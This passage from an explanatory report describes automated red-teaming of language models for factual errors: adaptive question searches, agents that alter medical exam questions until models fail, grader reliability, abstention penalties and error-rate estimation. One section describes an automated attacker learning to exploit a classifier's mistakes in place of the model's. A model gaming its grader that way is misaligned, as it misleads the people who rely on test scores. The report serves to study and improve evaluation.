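4. Choose a new fact for each question just asked. One time in five, take it from a relation on which the model's accuracy is below 40%. Otherwise, after a wrong answer, take a fact about one of the ten subjects most similar to the last one. After a right answer, take a fact at random.
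5. Repeat with the new questions, without using any fact twice.

If a model gets half of its answers right, about 40% of the questions in the next round follow up on wrong answers, 20% target weak relations, and 40% are still random.

Wang and colleagues tested nine models in one random round and five adaptive rounds. Each round had 9,000 questions, divided equally among the three question types and among three subject areas: the humanities, social science, and a group covering science, technology and mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models, averaged over the subject areas.

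| Question type | GPT-4o, random round | GPT-4o, first adaptive round | GPT-4o, fifth adaptive round | Claude Sonnet 4, random round | Claude Sonnet 4, first adaptive round | Claude Sonnet 4, fifth adaptive round | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 82 | 72 | 64 | 79 | 60 | 51 | 50 |
| Multiple choice | 78 | 65 | 52 | 72 | 57 | 41 | 25 |
| Open | 47 | 21 | 10 | 49 | 24 | 13 | Near 0 |

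The accuracies that Wang and colleagues report imply that GPT-4o answered about 24,500 of the 45,000 adaptive questions incorrectly. At its error rate in the random round, it would have answered about 13,900 incorrectly, so the adaptive search found roughly 75% more errors with the same number of questions.

The nine models together gave more than 250,000 wrong answers. Wang and colleagues paid about $400 to query them, or less than 0.2 cents per error. That figure excludes the researchers' time and the cost of their own computing.

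Some of these errors are forced guesses. The instructions limit the reply to "Yes" or "No", a letter or a short phrase, and the grading counts an abstention as wrong. A model that would answer a user with "I don't know" therefore has to guess or be marked wrong.

### Searching Wikipedia

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, search text instead of a database. Their method, stochastic error ascent (SEA), treats English Wikipedia as the source of truth, with 7.1 million articles and 28.8 million paragraphs. It works like this:

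1. Draw 40 paragraphs from 13 broad Wikipedia categories.
2. Have GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions and answers from each paragraph and reword them, to give 25 questions per paragraph.
3. Ask the model under test, and mark a paragraph as a source error if the model gets more than half of its questions wrong.
4. Find the 50 paragraphs most similar in meaning to each source error, and draw the next 40 at random from these.
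5. Record which paragraphs led to which, and stop following a source error if the model's average error rate on the paragraphs it led to is below 50%.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out.

To avoid comparing each source error with every paragraph in Wikipedia, the program first looks for similar article summaries and then compares paragraphs within those articles. The rewording in the second step makes a model less likely to fail only because of one awkward phrase.

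Song and colleagues tested eight models and compared SEA with AutoBencher, an earlier program that builds a difficult test on a given topic. With 2,000 questions each, the models got an average of 38% wrong with SEA and 30% with AutoBencher. They put SEA's cost at about $0.006 per error and AutoBencher's at nine times as much.

SEA also reportedly found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, a program that invents its own tasks without an outside source. That comparison is weaker because SEA's count is of paragraphs on which a model mostly failed, while the other program's count is of whole tasks that the model failed.

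Five students checked 1,000 of the questions and found that every answer matched the paragraph it came from. This shows that GPT-4o copied the facts correctly, but not that Wikipedia was right or that each question had only one good answer.

### Altering medical exam questions

In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) built agents that start from a question a model has answered correctly and alter it until the model fails, rather than looking for facts the model has never learned. The questions come from MedQA, a collection in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

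A controlling agent, which runs on OpenAI's o3 model, can use only six kinds of alteration:

| Alteration | What the agent changes | Correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | Replaces the correct option with one such as "None of the options are correct" | The new option |
| Question inversion | Asks, for example, which drug is *not* the best choice | All the options that were wrong before |
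| Choice expansion | Adds believable wrong options, up to eight or nine in total | Unchanged |
| Narrative distraction | Adds an irrelevant detail, such as a pet's diagnosis | Unchanged |
| Cognitive bait | Adds three sentences that favour a wrong answer, for example by suggesting that colleagues prefer it | Unchanged |
| Physiological impossibility | Changes a number to an impossible one, such as a body temperature of 48°C | A new option saying that the text contains false information |

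The agent reads the model's earlier answers and has up to five rounds to get a wrong answer, stopping as soon as it does. It uses one or two alterations at a time in the first three rounds and may combine more in the last two. Each round starts from the original question so that changes don't accumulate until the question makes no sense.

The median score of the 16 models on the unaltered questions was 86%. It fell to 80% when Pan and colleagues only told the models that more than one option could be correct. They then took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and let the agent attack them. The median model failed 94% of these, and the most resistant, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed 69%. A model that started at 86% and lost 94% of its correct answers would score about 5%.

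That fall looks enormous partly because a model has one chance to fail in the static test and five in the search. A model with a 43% chance of failing each of five independent rounds would have a 94% chance of failing at least once, and the agent also learns from earlier answers. Most models failed within three rounds.

The alterations also test more than medical knowledge. Question inversion caused the most failures, 60% on average, but it requires a model to select every option that was wrong before, and a partly correct selection counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues classify inversion, negation and choice expansion as unlikely in real use, but defend them as tests of whether a model understands the medicine or has memorised the exam. However, a model could also fail because it misread a long list of options.

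A second experiment used 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. The agent picked a criterion that the model had met, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and rewrote the prompt once to make the model violate it. It succeeded in 76% of cases on average across the six best-performing models. This result is more worrying than the one from MedQA, because the agent had only one attempt and used only distraction, bait and impossible numbers. But the failures include omissions, such as a reply that no longer mentions the emergency department, as well as false statements.

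Pan and colleagues test for hallucinations separately, using 131 fixed prompts instead of a search. The prompts come from the medical campaign by Chang, Farah and colleagues, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had failed all of them. The 94% figure therefore measures how easily the agents can change a correct exam answer, not how often a chatbot hallucinates.

A run of 100 MedQA questions costs $8 to $12, or roughly 10 cents per failure. That is far more than the other two searches cost, but much less than paying a doctor to write and grade the questions.

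### When the search exploits the grader

*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), an early paper on automated red-teaming, describes what to do when testers can't define a bad output in advance. The red team first samples a wide range of the model's outputs, then studies them and develops a classifier that recognises bad ones. Finally, it attacks the model with adversarial prompts, guided partly by the classifier's confidence that the output is harmful.

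When this design is used to search for falsehoods, the attacker gets the same reward for a false statement as for a true one that the classifier wrongly marks as false. Suppose the classifier has learned that sentences containing "never" are usually untrue. The attacker can then score well by getting the model to write "Warfarin never dissolves an existing clot", which is true. If such sentences are easier to produce than real falsehoods, training will teach the attacker to find the classifier's mistakes instead of the model's.

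Later systems make the grader harder to exploit. HalluHunter and SEA mark yes/no and multiple-choice answers against a stored answer, which clever wording can't change. Pan and colleagues did the same for MedQA, barred the agent from inventing new kinds of alteration, and had doctors check samples of the altered questions. For HealthBench, where a model has to judge the replies, Pan and colleagues repeated the grading with models from a second company and found strong agreement.

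A search that follows a model's failures still follows errors in the reference answers too. If a database lists outdated doses for a class of drugs, a model that gives the current doses will appear to fail. HalluHunter would then treat "recommended dose" as a weak relation and generate more questions about doses. A fixed test would contain the same faulty records, but it would not add questions based on similar ones.

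The published results contain possible signs of this. HalluHunter grades answers to open questions by their similarity to the stored answer, and in a sample of 500 answers, about 22% of those it marked as errors were correct. Each such mistake can steer the search towards more subjects of the same kind. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored only 44.9% on yes/no questions about social science in the fifth adaptive round. Guessing would give about 50%, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance in 1,000 questions. The search may have found facts that the model consistently gets wrong, but faulty reference answers or refusals could produce the same score.

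Doctors judged 14% of the questions in the choice-expansion sample invalid, compared with 3% or 4% for impossible numbers and inversion. The share could be higher among the questions the model failed, as in any set of questions selected for failure, so a red team should check a sample of the failures as well as a sample of all the questions.

### Many errors, few weaknesses

A search that follows up on wrong answers beats random questioning only if errors cluster. If a model's errors were scattered evenly, a wrong answer about one drug wouldn't make a wrong answer about the next any more likely. Because errors do cluster, the search finds many of them quickly, but many may come from the same gap in the model's knowledge.

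Wang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered only 260 of 831 questions about prime factors correctly. A developer would probably see the 571 errors as one weakness, poor factorisation, and could fix most of it with a calculator. GPT-4o had a similar weakness in nuclear physics, where it answered 74 of 287 questions about binding energy correctly. SimpleQA's questions about Colombian towns are repetitive even though people wrote them, and a program can generate far more repetitive questions.

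HalluHunter's random questions limit the clustering. Wang and colleagues measured breadth as the share of unused subjects that were directly linked to one the search had used. The adaptive search averaged 47%, compared with 41% for the same number of random questions, but it did worse than random selection on two of the three question types in social science. The measure counts links between subjects rather than kinds of mistake, so a search could score well even if it asked hundreds of questions about prime factors.

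Focusing more on weak relations did not help much. When Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold for a weak relation from 40% to 30% accuracy, the models' final accuracy hardly changed (37.1% compared with 37.3%), but coverage fell from 47% to 42%.

SEA picks questions at random only in its first batch, so it depends on pruning to avoid getting stuck. Its search still drifted towards sport and similar topics. The questions it finds also depend on the model it is testing. Most models did well on the questions SEA found by testing GPT-4o, but did poorly on those it found by testing DeepSeek-V3.

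Clusters of errors are useful for repairing a model if testers report them as clusters. A hospital learns more from "the model confuses doses for children and adults in these four drug classes" than from a total of 3,000 errors. Testers could group the errors by relation or topic, report the number of groups, and limit the number of search questions about each.

Training a model on its individual errors may not make it more accurate on other questions. In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2, a model from 2023, on 900 questions it had got wrong. Its accuracy on the same facts, asked in a different format, rose from 35.3% to 68.5%. On 500 unrelated yes/no questions, its accuracy barely changed, from 35.2% to 35.5%. Both scores are well below chance, which suggests that the model had trouble with the format and makes the comparison hard to interpret.

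### Fresh questions about easy facts

Automated searches produce new questions on every run, so a model can't have memorised the exact questions and answers. Simple rules are often enough to write the questions. In a sample of 200 of HalluHunter's rule-based questions, 98.5% kept the intended meaning, although some had grammatical errors, which the researchers used ChatGPT to correct.

Even when the questions are newly worded, the facts they test come from Wikipedia and Wikidata, which are public, so developers can train on them. Learning those facts would do no harm, but the model's score would then overstate how well it knows subjects that the two sources cover poorly. Developers can also train against a known method of attack, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could adapt to their six alterations.

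The errors a search can find also depend on its source. HalluHunter generates an open question only if the database lists a single answer, so it can cover a country's capital but not a question that any of the country's cities would answer. SEA needs a paragraph that contains the answer. Neither method can easily generate questions about whether a tenant should accept a settlement, or how an old man with kidney disease should treat his back pain, because the answers depend on several facts and on judgement. Such questions are common in law and medicine, and they may produce different errors from questions about a single fact.

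Replacing Wikidata with a medical database would bring the questions closer to what patients ask, but the method would need changes. HalluHunter writes questions whose answer is "no" by swapping in a wrong object, as in "Is London the capital of the USA?" This is safe for capitals because a country usually has only one, but it would be dangerous for drug interactions. If the program replaced ibuprofen with a drug that the database doesn't list as interacting with warfarin, the true answer might still be "yes", because the database may be missing that interaction.

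Even when the source is good, an automated search can drift toward questions that users rarely ask. The search selects for whatever makes the model fail, and obscure questions do that more reliably than common ones. Few people ask a chatbot for the binding energy of an isotope, and fewer still require the answer in one phrase. The share of wrong answers in the last round therefore does not measure how often the model is wrong in ordinary use.

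A medical red team could keep an automated search closer to realistic questions by starting from ones that patients have sent and letting the program vary only the drug, the dose or the patient's age. This would find fewer errors per dollar than an unrestricted search, but a pharmacist could check each failure against prescribing guidance, and patients might encounter most of the errors it found.

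## Deciding whether an answer is wrong

Before anyone can count the errors in a campaign, a grader has to decide which answers contain one. The usual methods are to compare the answer with a reference answer, split it into claims and check each one, have an expert read it, or have a model with web search check it. Many campaigns combine these methods.

Suppose the man on warfarin asks again whether he can take ibuprofen for his back, and the reference answer is "no". The table shows how each method would probably treat four hypothetical replies.

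| Reply | Matching the reference | Checking each claim | Expert review | Model grader with web access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the two drugs don't interact." | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| "No, because ibuprofen destroys vitamin K." | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| "Ibuprofen eases back pain. Take it with food, and no more than 1,200 mg a day." | Caught, because it doesn't say no | Missed | Caught | Missed, unless its instructions cover omissions |
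| "No", with a citation to a real paper about something else | Missed | Missed, if the grader checks only that the paper exists | Caught only if the expert reads the paper | Caught only if the model opens the paper |

The vitamin K reply gives the right advice for a false reason. It could still hurt him, because he might conclude that a vitamin K supplement makes ibuprofen safe and take one, which would weaken the effect of his warfarin. The reply about taking ibuprofen with food contains only statements that are true in general, but it omits the warning he needed about combining ibuprofen with warfarin.

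### Matching a reference answer

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer without any judgement. Short written answers are harder, because a correct answer can differ from the reference in spelling, word order or detail. HalluHunter's similarity scoring, for example, marked some correct answers as errors. Many tests now use a language model to check whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing, which doesn't require knowledge of medicine or law.

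Changing that model can still change the scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, switched three of its tests to a newer grader, GPT-5.6 Luna. One was AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on subjects including health and law. Most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point, but the score of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose by 2.7 points. The company updated another test at the same time, so the new grader may not have caused the whole rise.

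Matching works best when the entire answer is a name, a number or a choice. In a longer reply, it checks only the part that answers the question, so it misses any false explanation around it.

### Checking each claim

For longer replies, graders can count claims. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *DAHL*, did this with 8,573 questions generated from biomedical research papers. Their system has four steps:

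1. Remove repeated and unfinished sentences from the response.
2. Have GPT-4o split the rest into units that each carry one piece of information.
3. Have a second model, which can search the web, mark each unit true or false.
4. Divide the number of true units by the total, and average the result over all responses.

The score depends on how the answer is split into claims. Human annotators treated "The patient is completely unconscious and immobile" as two claims, while GPT-4o left it as one. If the patient is unconscious but can move, the annotators' split gives one error in two claims, while GPT-4o's gives one error in one.

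Splitting a response into claims also removes context, so a claim such as "This patient is not aware of the procedure" means little on its own. The annotators looked at the neighbouring sentences, but the checking model tended to mark such claims false or unknown. A single "unknown" excluded the whole response from the score, which probably excluded long responses more often than short ones.

On 99 responses, the automated scores correlated at 0.55 with the human scores, so one set accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the other. Seo and colleagues used models from 2024, and a current system would probably do better. But even a better model can't evaluate a sentence if it isn't told which patient the sentence is about.

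To check GPT-5's responses for factual errors, OpenAI had its o3 model list the relevant factual claims in each response, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Other instances of o3 then checked the claims online in batches of ten. Each instance also received the original question and the full response, so it could read the claims in context, and could mark each claim true, false or unsure.

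A list of the claims in a reply doesn't show what the reply left out, so testers also need criteria like the ones doctors wrote for HealthBench. A criterion for the warfarin question could require the reply to mention bleeding.

Criteria like these tend to reward length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) therefore adjusts HealthBench scores, subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points for shorter replies. Of the five models it compares, GPT-5.1 had the highest score before the adjustment (64.2) and the lowest after it (50.9), because its replies averaged more than 4,200 characters. GPT-5.5 averaged about 2,300 characters and fell only from 58.4 to 56.5.

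A test can also require an answer to be both complete and accurate. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, an answer to a question about a long medical record passes only if at least two of three model graders find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record.

The grader also has to open any source the answer cites. Searching the web for the statement isn't enough, because another page may support it even though the cited source doesn't, and a lawyer who copied that citation into a court filing would still be in trouble.

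### Expert review

Experts can notice a missing warning without a list of criteria and judge whether an error would matter to a patient or client. But they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. In the Stanford-led study of legal research tools, an additional grader disagreed with about 15% of the original labels. That check covered only 48 responses, so the true rate of disagreement could be from about 6% to 28%.

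Disagreement on 15% of labels would affect about 30 of the 202 responses from each tool. The hallucination counts for Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool differ by about 32. Relabeling disputed responses usually raises a tool's count in some cases and lowers it in others, which partly cancels out, so a different grader would probably still find a gap between these two tools but might not if the gap were only two or three percentage points.

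Experts who agree can still be wrong, for example if they all trained under the same outdated guideline. An expert who recognises the name of a real case or paper may also accept a citation without rereading the source.

### Model graders with web access

A model grader with web access can check thousands of claims against current sources. OpenAI used one to grade GPT-5's responses to prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. People then independently judged whether claims the grader had extracted were correct, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did.

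OpenAI doesn't report what proportion of the sampled claims people judged false, so that 75% agreement is hard to interpret. If the proportion was 10%, a grader that marked every claim true would agree with people 90% of the time without finding a single error. If it was 50%, the same grader would agree only half the time, and 75% would be a substantial improvement.

Inspecting disagreements also can't reveal claims that the grader and the people both got wrong, perhaps because they relied on the same website. Since the grader extracted the claims itself, the comparison doesn't test whether it missed any claims.

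Agreement is usually higher on narrower tasks. Szelestey and colleagues used a model grader that only had to decide whether an answer exposed a falsehood the testers had written and planted, and it matched human reviewers on 90–95% of a sample.

Model graders make some systematic mistakes. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to grade medical answers and had people review about 10% of them. GPT-5 tended to give too much credit when an answer's sympathetic wording hid a missing safety step. Most of the reviewers' corrections came from cases involving suicidal thoughts, chest pain or drug interactions. A red-teaming campaign that relied on such a grader would miss some of the most important errors.

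A grader can also raise false alarms because of how testers prepare the material. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on representative ChatGPT prompts, it saw an apparent increase in fabricated facts. OpenAI suspects that some of these were false positives caused by the process that removes personal details from conversations, and says it will investigate.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Testers who know how often a grader is wrong can correct its count. Sensitivity is the share of false claims that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of true claims that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged claims are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

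observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a grader with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 5% of a model's claims. The true rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or about 2.6%. Out of 1,000 claims, the grader would produce roughly these results:

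| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 21 | 29 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 26 | 974 | 1,000 |

More than half of the grader's flags are false alarms, even though it judges nearly 97% of the claims correctly. True claims are so much more common than false ones that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more false alarms than real errors caught.

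The corrected figure depends heavily on specificity. With the same 5% flagged, a specificity of 99% would give a true rate of 5.1%, and 95% would give zero. Small validation samples can't estimate specificity precisely enough to distinguish these cases. If the grader passes 97% of 200 claims that people have confirmed are true, its actual specificity could be anywhere from about 94% to 99%.

False alarms can also hide progress. If a new model halved the true error rate from 2.6% to 1.3%, the same grader would flag 4.0% of its claims, so the observed rate would fall by only a fifth.

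To estimate sensitivity, people have to check claims that the grader passed as well as those it flagged. In the example, checking all 50 flags would expose the 29 false alarms but none of the five missed errors. A single agreement figure like OpenAI's 75% combines false alarms and missed errors, so outsiders can't use it to correct the GPT-5 results.

The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates for every model. The correction would be misleading if the grader were more lenient with models from its own company, or if an automated attacker had learned to exploit the grader.

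### Counting claims or counting responses

OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims are 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contain an error only 3% less often. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

The share of correct claims can't have risen by 23% if more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were already correct, because 1.23 times 81.3% is 100%. OpenAI probably means that the share of false claims fell by 23%.

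If each claim has a probability *q* of being false, and errors are independent, the chance that a response with *c* claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᶜ

Suppose the older model makes 8 claims per response and 2% of them are false. About 14.9% of its responses then contain an error. If the newer model reduces the share of false claims by 23%, to 1.54%, but makes 10 claims per response, about 14.4% of its responses contain an error. In this invented example, a substantial improvement in individual claims almost disappears when whole responses are compared.

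Real errors cluster because one misreading of a question may make several claims wrong. The response-level error rate is therefore lower than the formula gives, though it still tends to rise with the number of claims.

Both claim-level and response-level error rates can mislead. A model can lower its claim-level rate by padding its responses. If a response has one false claim out of eight, adding eight obvious truths halves its error rate from 12.5% to 6.25%, but the reader still gets the false claim. A response-level rate penalises useful detail, and it counts a response with one wrong date the same as one with six dangerous mistakes. Someone comparing two models needs both rates and the average number of claims per response.

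According to OpenAI, the share of claims with an error was 26% smaller for GPT-5's main chat model than for GPT-4o, and the share of responses with a major error was 44% smaller. These figures differ in the severity of the errors counted as well as in the unit of counting, because only the claim-level rate included minor errors.

### Scoring abstentions

A response that declines to answer has no claims to check. Seo and colleagues left such responses out of their score, so the score favours models that decline hard questions.

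Accuracy alone does not distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that answers falsely. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about people, places and other subjects, two small older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama gave a false description of 30.0% and Gemma of 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma less than 3%. Two more recent models, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, each declined about half, which limits their usefulness. *KGHaluBench* suggests that a model that abstains should tell the user how to find reliable information.

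Because scoring by accuracy encourages guessing, Kalai and colleagues proposed a penalty tied to how confident the model should be before it answers. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer costs 1 point if *t* is 0.5, 3 points if it is 0.75, and 9 points if it is 0.9.

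The table applies the rule to results OpenAI published for three of its 2025 models, tested on SimpleQA without web access. The last three columns give points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | No penalty | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 55 | 15 | −65 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
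| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| A program that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, o4-mini ranks slightly above gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. At *t* = 0.75, gpt-5-thinking-mini also overtakes gpt-5-thinking, which got more than twice as many questions right. The program that always abstains beats all three at that threshold, so a penalised score is informative only alongside accuracy. OpenAI didn't tell the models about any penalty, and they might have declined more questions if it had.

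The right value of *t*, the required confidence, depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A value of 0.9 or higher seems reasonable for a question about a drug interaction, which a patient could take to a pharmacist instead. For a pub quiz, 0.5 is probably too strict.

A score with *t* = 0.5 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) uses this score under the name "effective reliability". The paper also measures whether a model abstains on the right questions, by comparing its abstentions with the answers it would otherwise have given. Suppose a model declines 20 questions, 15 of which it would have answered wrongly, and gives wrong answers to 15 others. Three-quarters of its abstentions prevented an error, but they prevented only half of its potential errors. A hospital could use the second figure to estimate how many wrong answers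 would still reach its staff.

### What a "hallucination rate" divides by

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed AA-Omniscience to test both what a model knows and whether it abstains when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* presents the current version, which has a net score that works like the rule with *t* = 0.5. It also has a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly.

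Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. These figures imply that out of 100 questions, it got 68 right and about 22 wrong, and declined or partly answered the remaining 10 or so. Those results give three different error rates.

| The 22 wrong answers as a share of | Rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 22% | How often asking a question produces a wrong answer |
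| The 90 questions with a right or wrong answer | 24% | How often a definite answer is wrong |
| The 32 questions it did not get right | 69% | How often the model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one |

A reader who mistook 69% for the share of all answers that were wrong would think the model is usually mistaken. The lowest rate on the same page is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so at most 4% of all its answers were wrong. If it got half of the questions right, only 2% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong.

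The rate can also exaggerate a change between two versions of a model. In September 2026, using an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had risen from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. Accuracy had also risen, from 65.4% to 67.2%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8%, and the net score didn't change.

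Even specialist writers misread the hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. The article then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, but under that definition its correct and incorrect answers would total 142%. With the correct denominator, about 40% of the answers were wrong, which fits the net score of 13 in the same article.

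Other tests define the hallucination rate differently. OpenAI's hallucination rates for SimpleQA are shares of all questions. Under the definition in AA-Omniscience, the 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini would become 33%, and the 75% for o4-mini would become 99%. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a model as hallucinating if it answers when it should have abstained. One of the paper's tests consists of 100 TruthfulQA questions without supporting text, and abstaining is the only response it counts as correct. A model that answered one truthfully from memory would therefore count as hallucinating.

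### How serious the error is

An error count gives a wrong publication date the same weight as a tenfold overdose, while a severity scale separates the two. OpenAI's scale for GPT-5 has only minor and major errors. Many hospitals grade medication errors by harm, from none to death, and a medical red-teaming campaign could grade answers by the harm they would probably cause. Graders need written rules and examples for each level, because two doctors may agree that a dose is wrong but disagree about whether it is dangerous.

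Testers often turn such grades into points and publish the average, which can hide the worst answers. Feier and colleagues tested 11 models on 690 clinical scenarios, chosen at random from 1,500 that three clinicians prepared. Many scenarios included complications such as missing context or conflicting details. GPT-5 graded each response on seven dimensions, and the researchers combined the results into a score from 0 to 1. The table shows results for five of the models.

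| Model | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.1 had the third-highest mean score of the 11 models but scored zero on at least one scenario. A single zero among 690 scores lowers the mean by less than 0.0015, so readers can't detect it from the mean alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, never scored below 0.53.

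Feier and colleagues conclude that the spread of scores and the worst failures indicate clinical reliability better than the mean does. They are right that a hospital should look at both, but the lowest score is a weak basis for ranking models. It can rest on a single answer, and adding scenarios can only lower it. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost about 78 of the 690 available points, compared with about 19 for Claude Opus 4.1, so it gave many more mediocre answers. The number of answers below a fixed level of safety would be more stable than the lowest score and more informative than the mean.

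A score of zero isn't necessarily a factual error, because the scenarios also cover privacy, bias and ethics, and Feier and colleagues don't describe the responses that scored zero. They also don't give figures for how often reviewers changed GPT-5's grades or agreed with each other. GPT-5 graded its own answers as well as the other models' and ranked second. All nine authors work for John Snow Labs, a company that sells AI software for healthcare, and they don't identify the developer of X-BAI, the model with the highest mean score.

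In some tests, good marks can't offset a serious error. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal test from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Models produce documents for 120 private tasks, and a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. A hospital could apply the same rule to any answer that might seriously harm a patient, and publish the number of such answers next to the average score.

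## From failures found to an error rate

Even with perfect grading, a campaign measures errors only on its own questions. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a hallucination rate as an average over a particular distribution of inputs, so one model can have a high rate on invented diseases and a low one on country capitals. A hospital that wants to know the error rate in use has to infer it from the campaign's results, and the inference has four premises:

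1. The questions resemble those that users ask, in the same proportions.
2. The tested system is the one people use, with the same search tools and settings.
3. The grading is right.
4. The sample is large enough.

Red-teamers deliberately choose questions that don't represent what users usually ask. They write questions with false premises, or keep questions that a model has already failed, because ordinary questions would use up most of their budget on correct answers. Realistic wording alone doesn't make a set of questions representative. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes a test for which the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, designed prompts to resemble citizens' own questions. Prompts like these can still give the wrong overall error rate if, for example, half of them concern a benefit that few people ask about.

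Testers usually break the other three premises by accident or to save money. A team that tests a model with search switched off isn't testing the chatbot that patients use. Adversarial selection also makes grading less reliable, because it tends to collect questions with wrong reference answers. A team that needs a pharmacist to check every answer can rarely afford a large sample.

### Reweighting the results

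If testers know how often users ask each type of question, they can correct for the campaign's unusual mix:

rate in use = Σ (share in use × error rate for that type)

The sum runs over all the types of question. The table applies the formula to an invented campaign.

| Type of question | Share of campaign | Share in use | Error rate | Adds to campaign rate | Adds to rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
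| False premise | 40% | 2% | 50% | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| Time-sensitive | 40% | 8% | 20% | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary | 20% | 90% | 2% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 28.4% | 4.4% |

The campaign reports an error rate more than six times the rate in use, although every measurement in it is correct.

Ordinary questions cause the most errors in use, but the campaign contains few of them. If it has 500 questions, the 2% error rate for ordinary questions comes from two wrong answers out of 100, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Because of that uncertainty alone, the overall error rate in use could be between 2.8% and 8.9%. The overall rate also depends on how common each type of question is. If 5% of users' questions had a false premise instead of 2%, and ordinary questions fell by the same amount, the rate would be 5.8%.

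Reweighting corrects for how many questions of each type the campaign contains, but not for which questions the testers picked within each type. Suppose they kept only the hardest time-sensitive questions, and the model gets just 5% of users' time-sensitive questions wrong. The error rate in use is then 3.2%. The reweighted estimate would be too high, and nobody could tell from the campaign's results alone.

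The formula also needs an error rate for every type. Suppose that 5% of users' questions are about uploaded laboratory reports, a type that nobody tested, and that ordinary questions make up 85% instead of 90%. The tested types then contribute 4.3 percentage points, and the overall error rate could be anything from 4.3% to 9.3%.

Testers can concentrate on difficult questions and still estimate the error rate in real use if they draw the questions at random from real ones. For example, a program might flag 1,000 of 100,000 real questions as risky. The testers grade 500 random questions from each group and find an error rate of 15% in the flagged group and 1% in the rest. Weighting each rate by its group's share of the real questions gives an overall estimate of 0.01 × 15% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.1%.

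### Replaying real conversations

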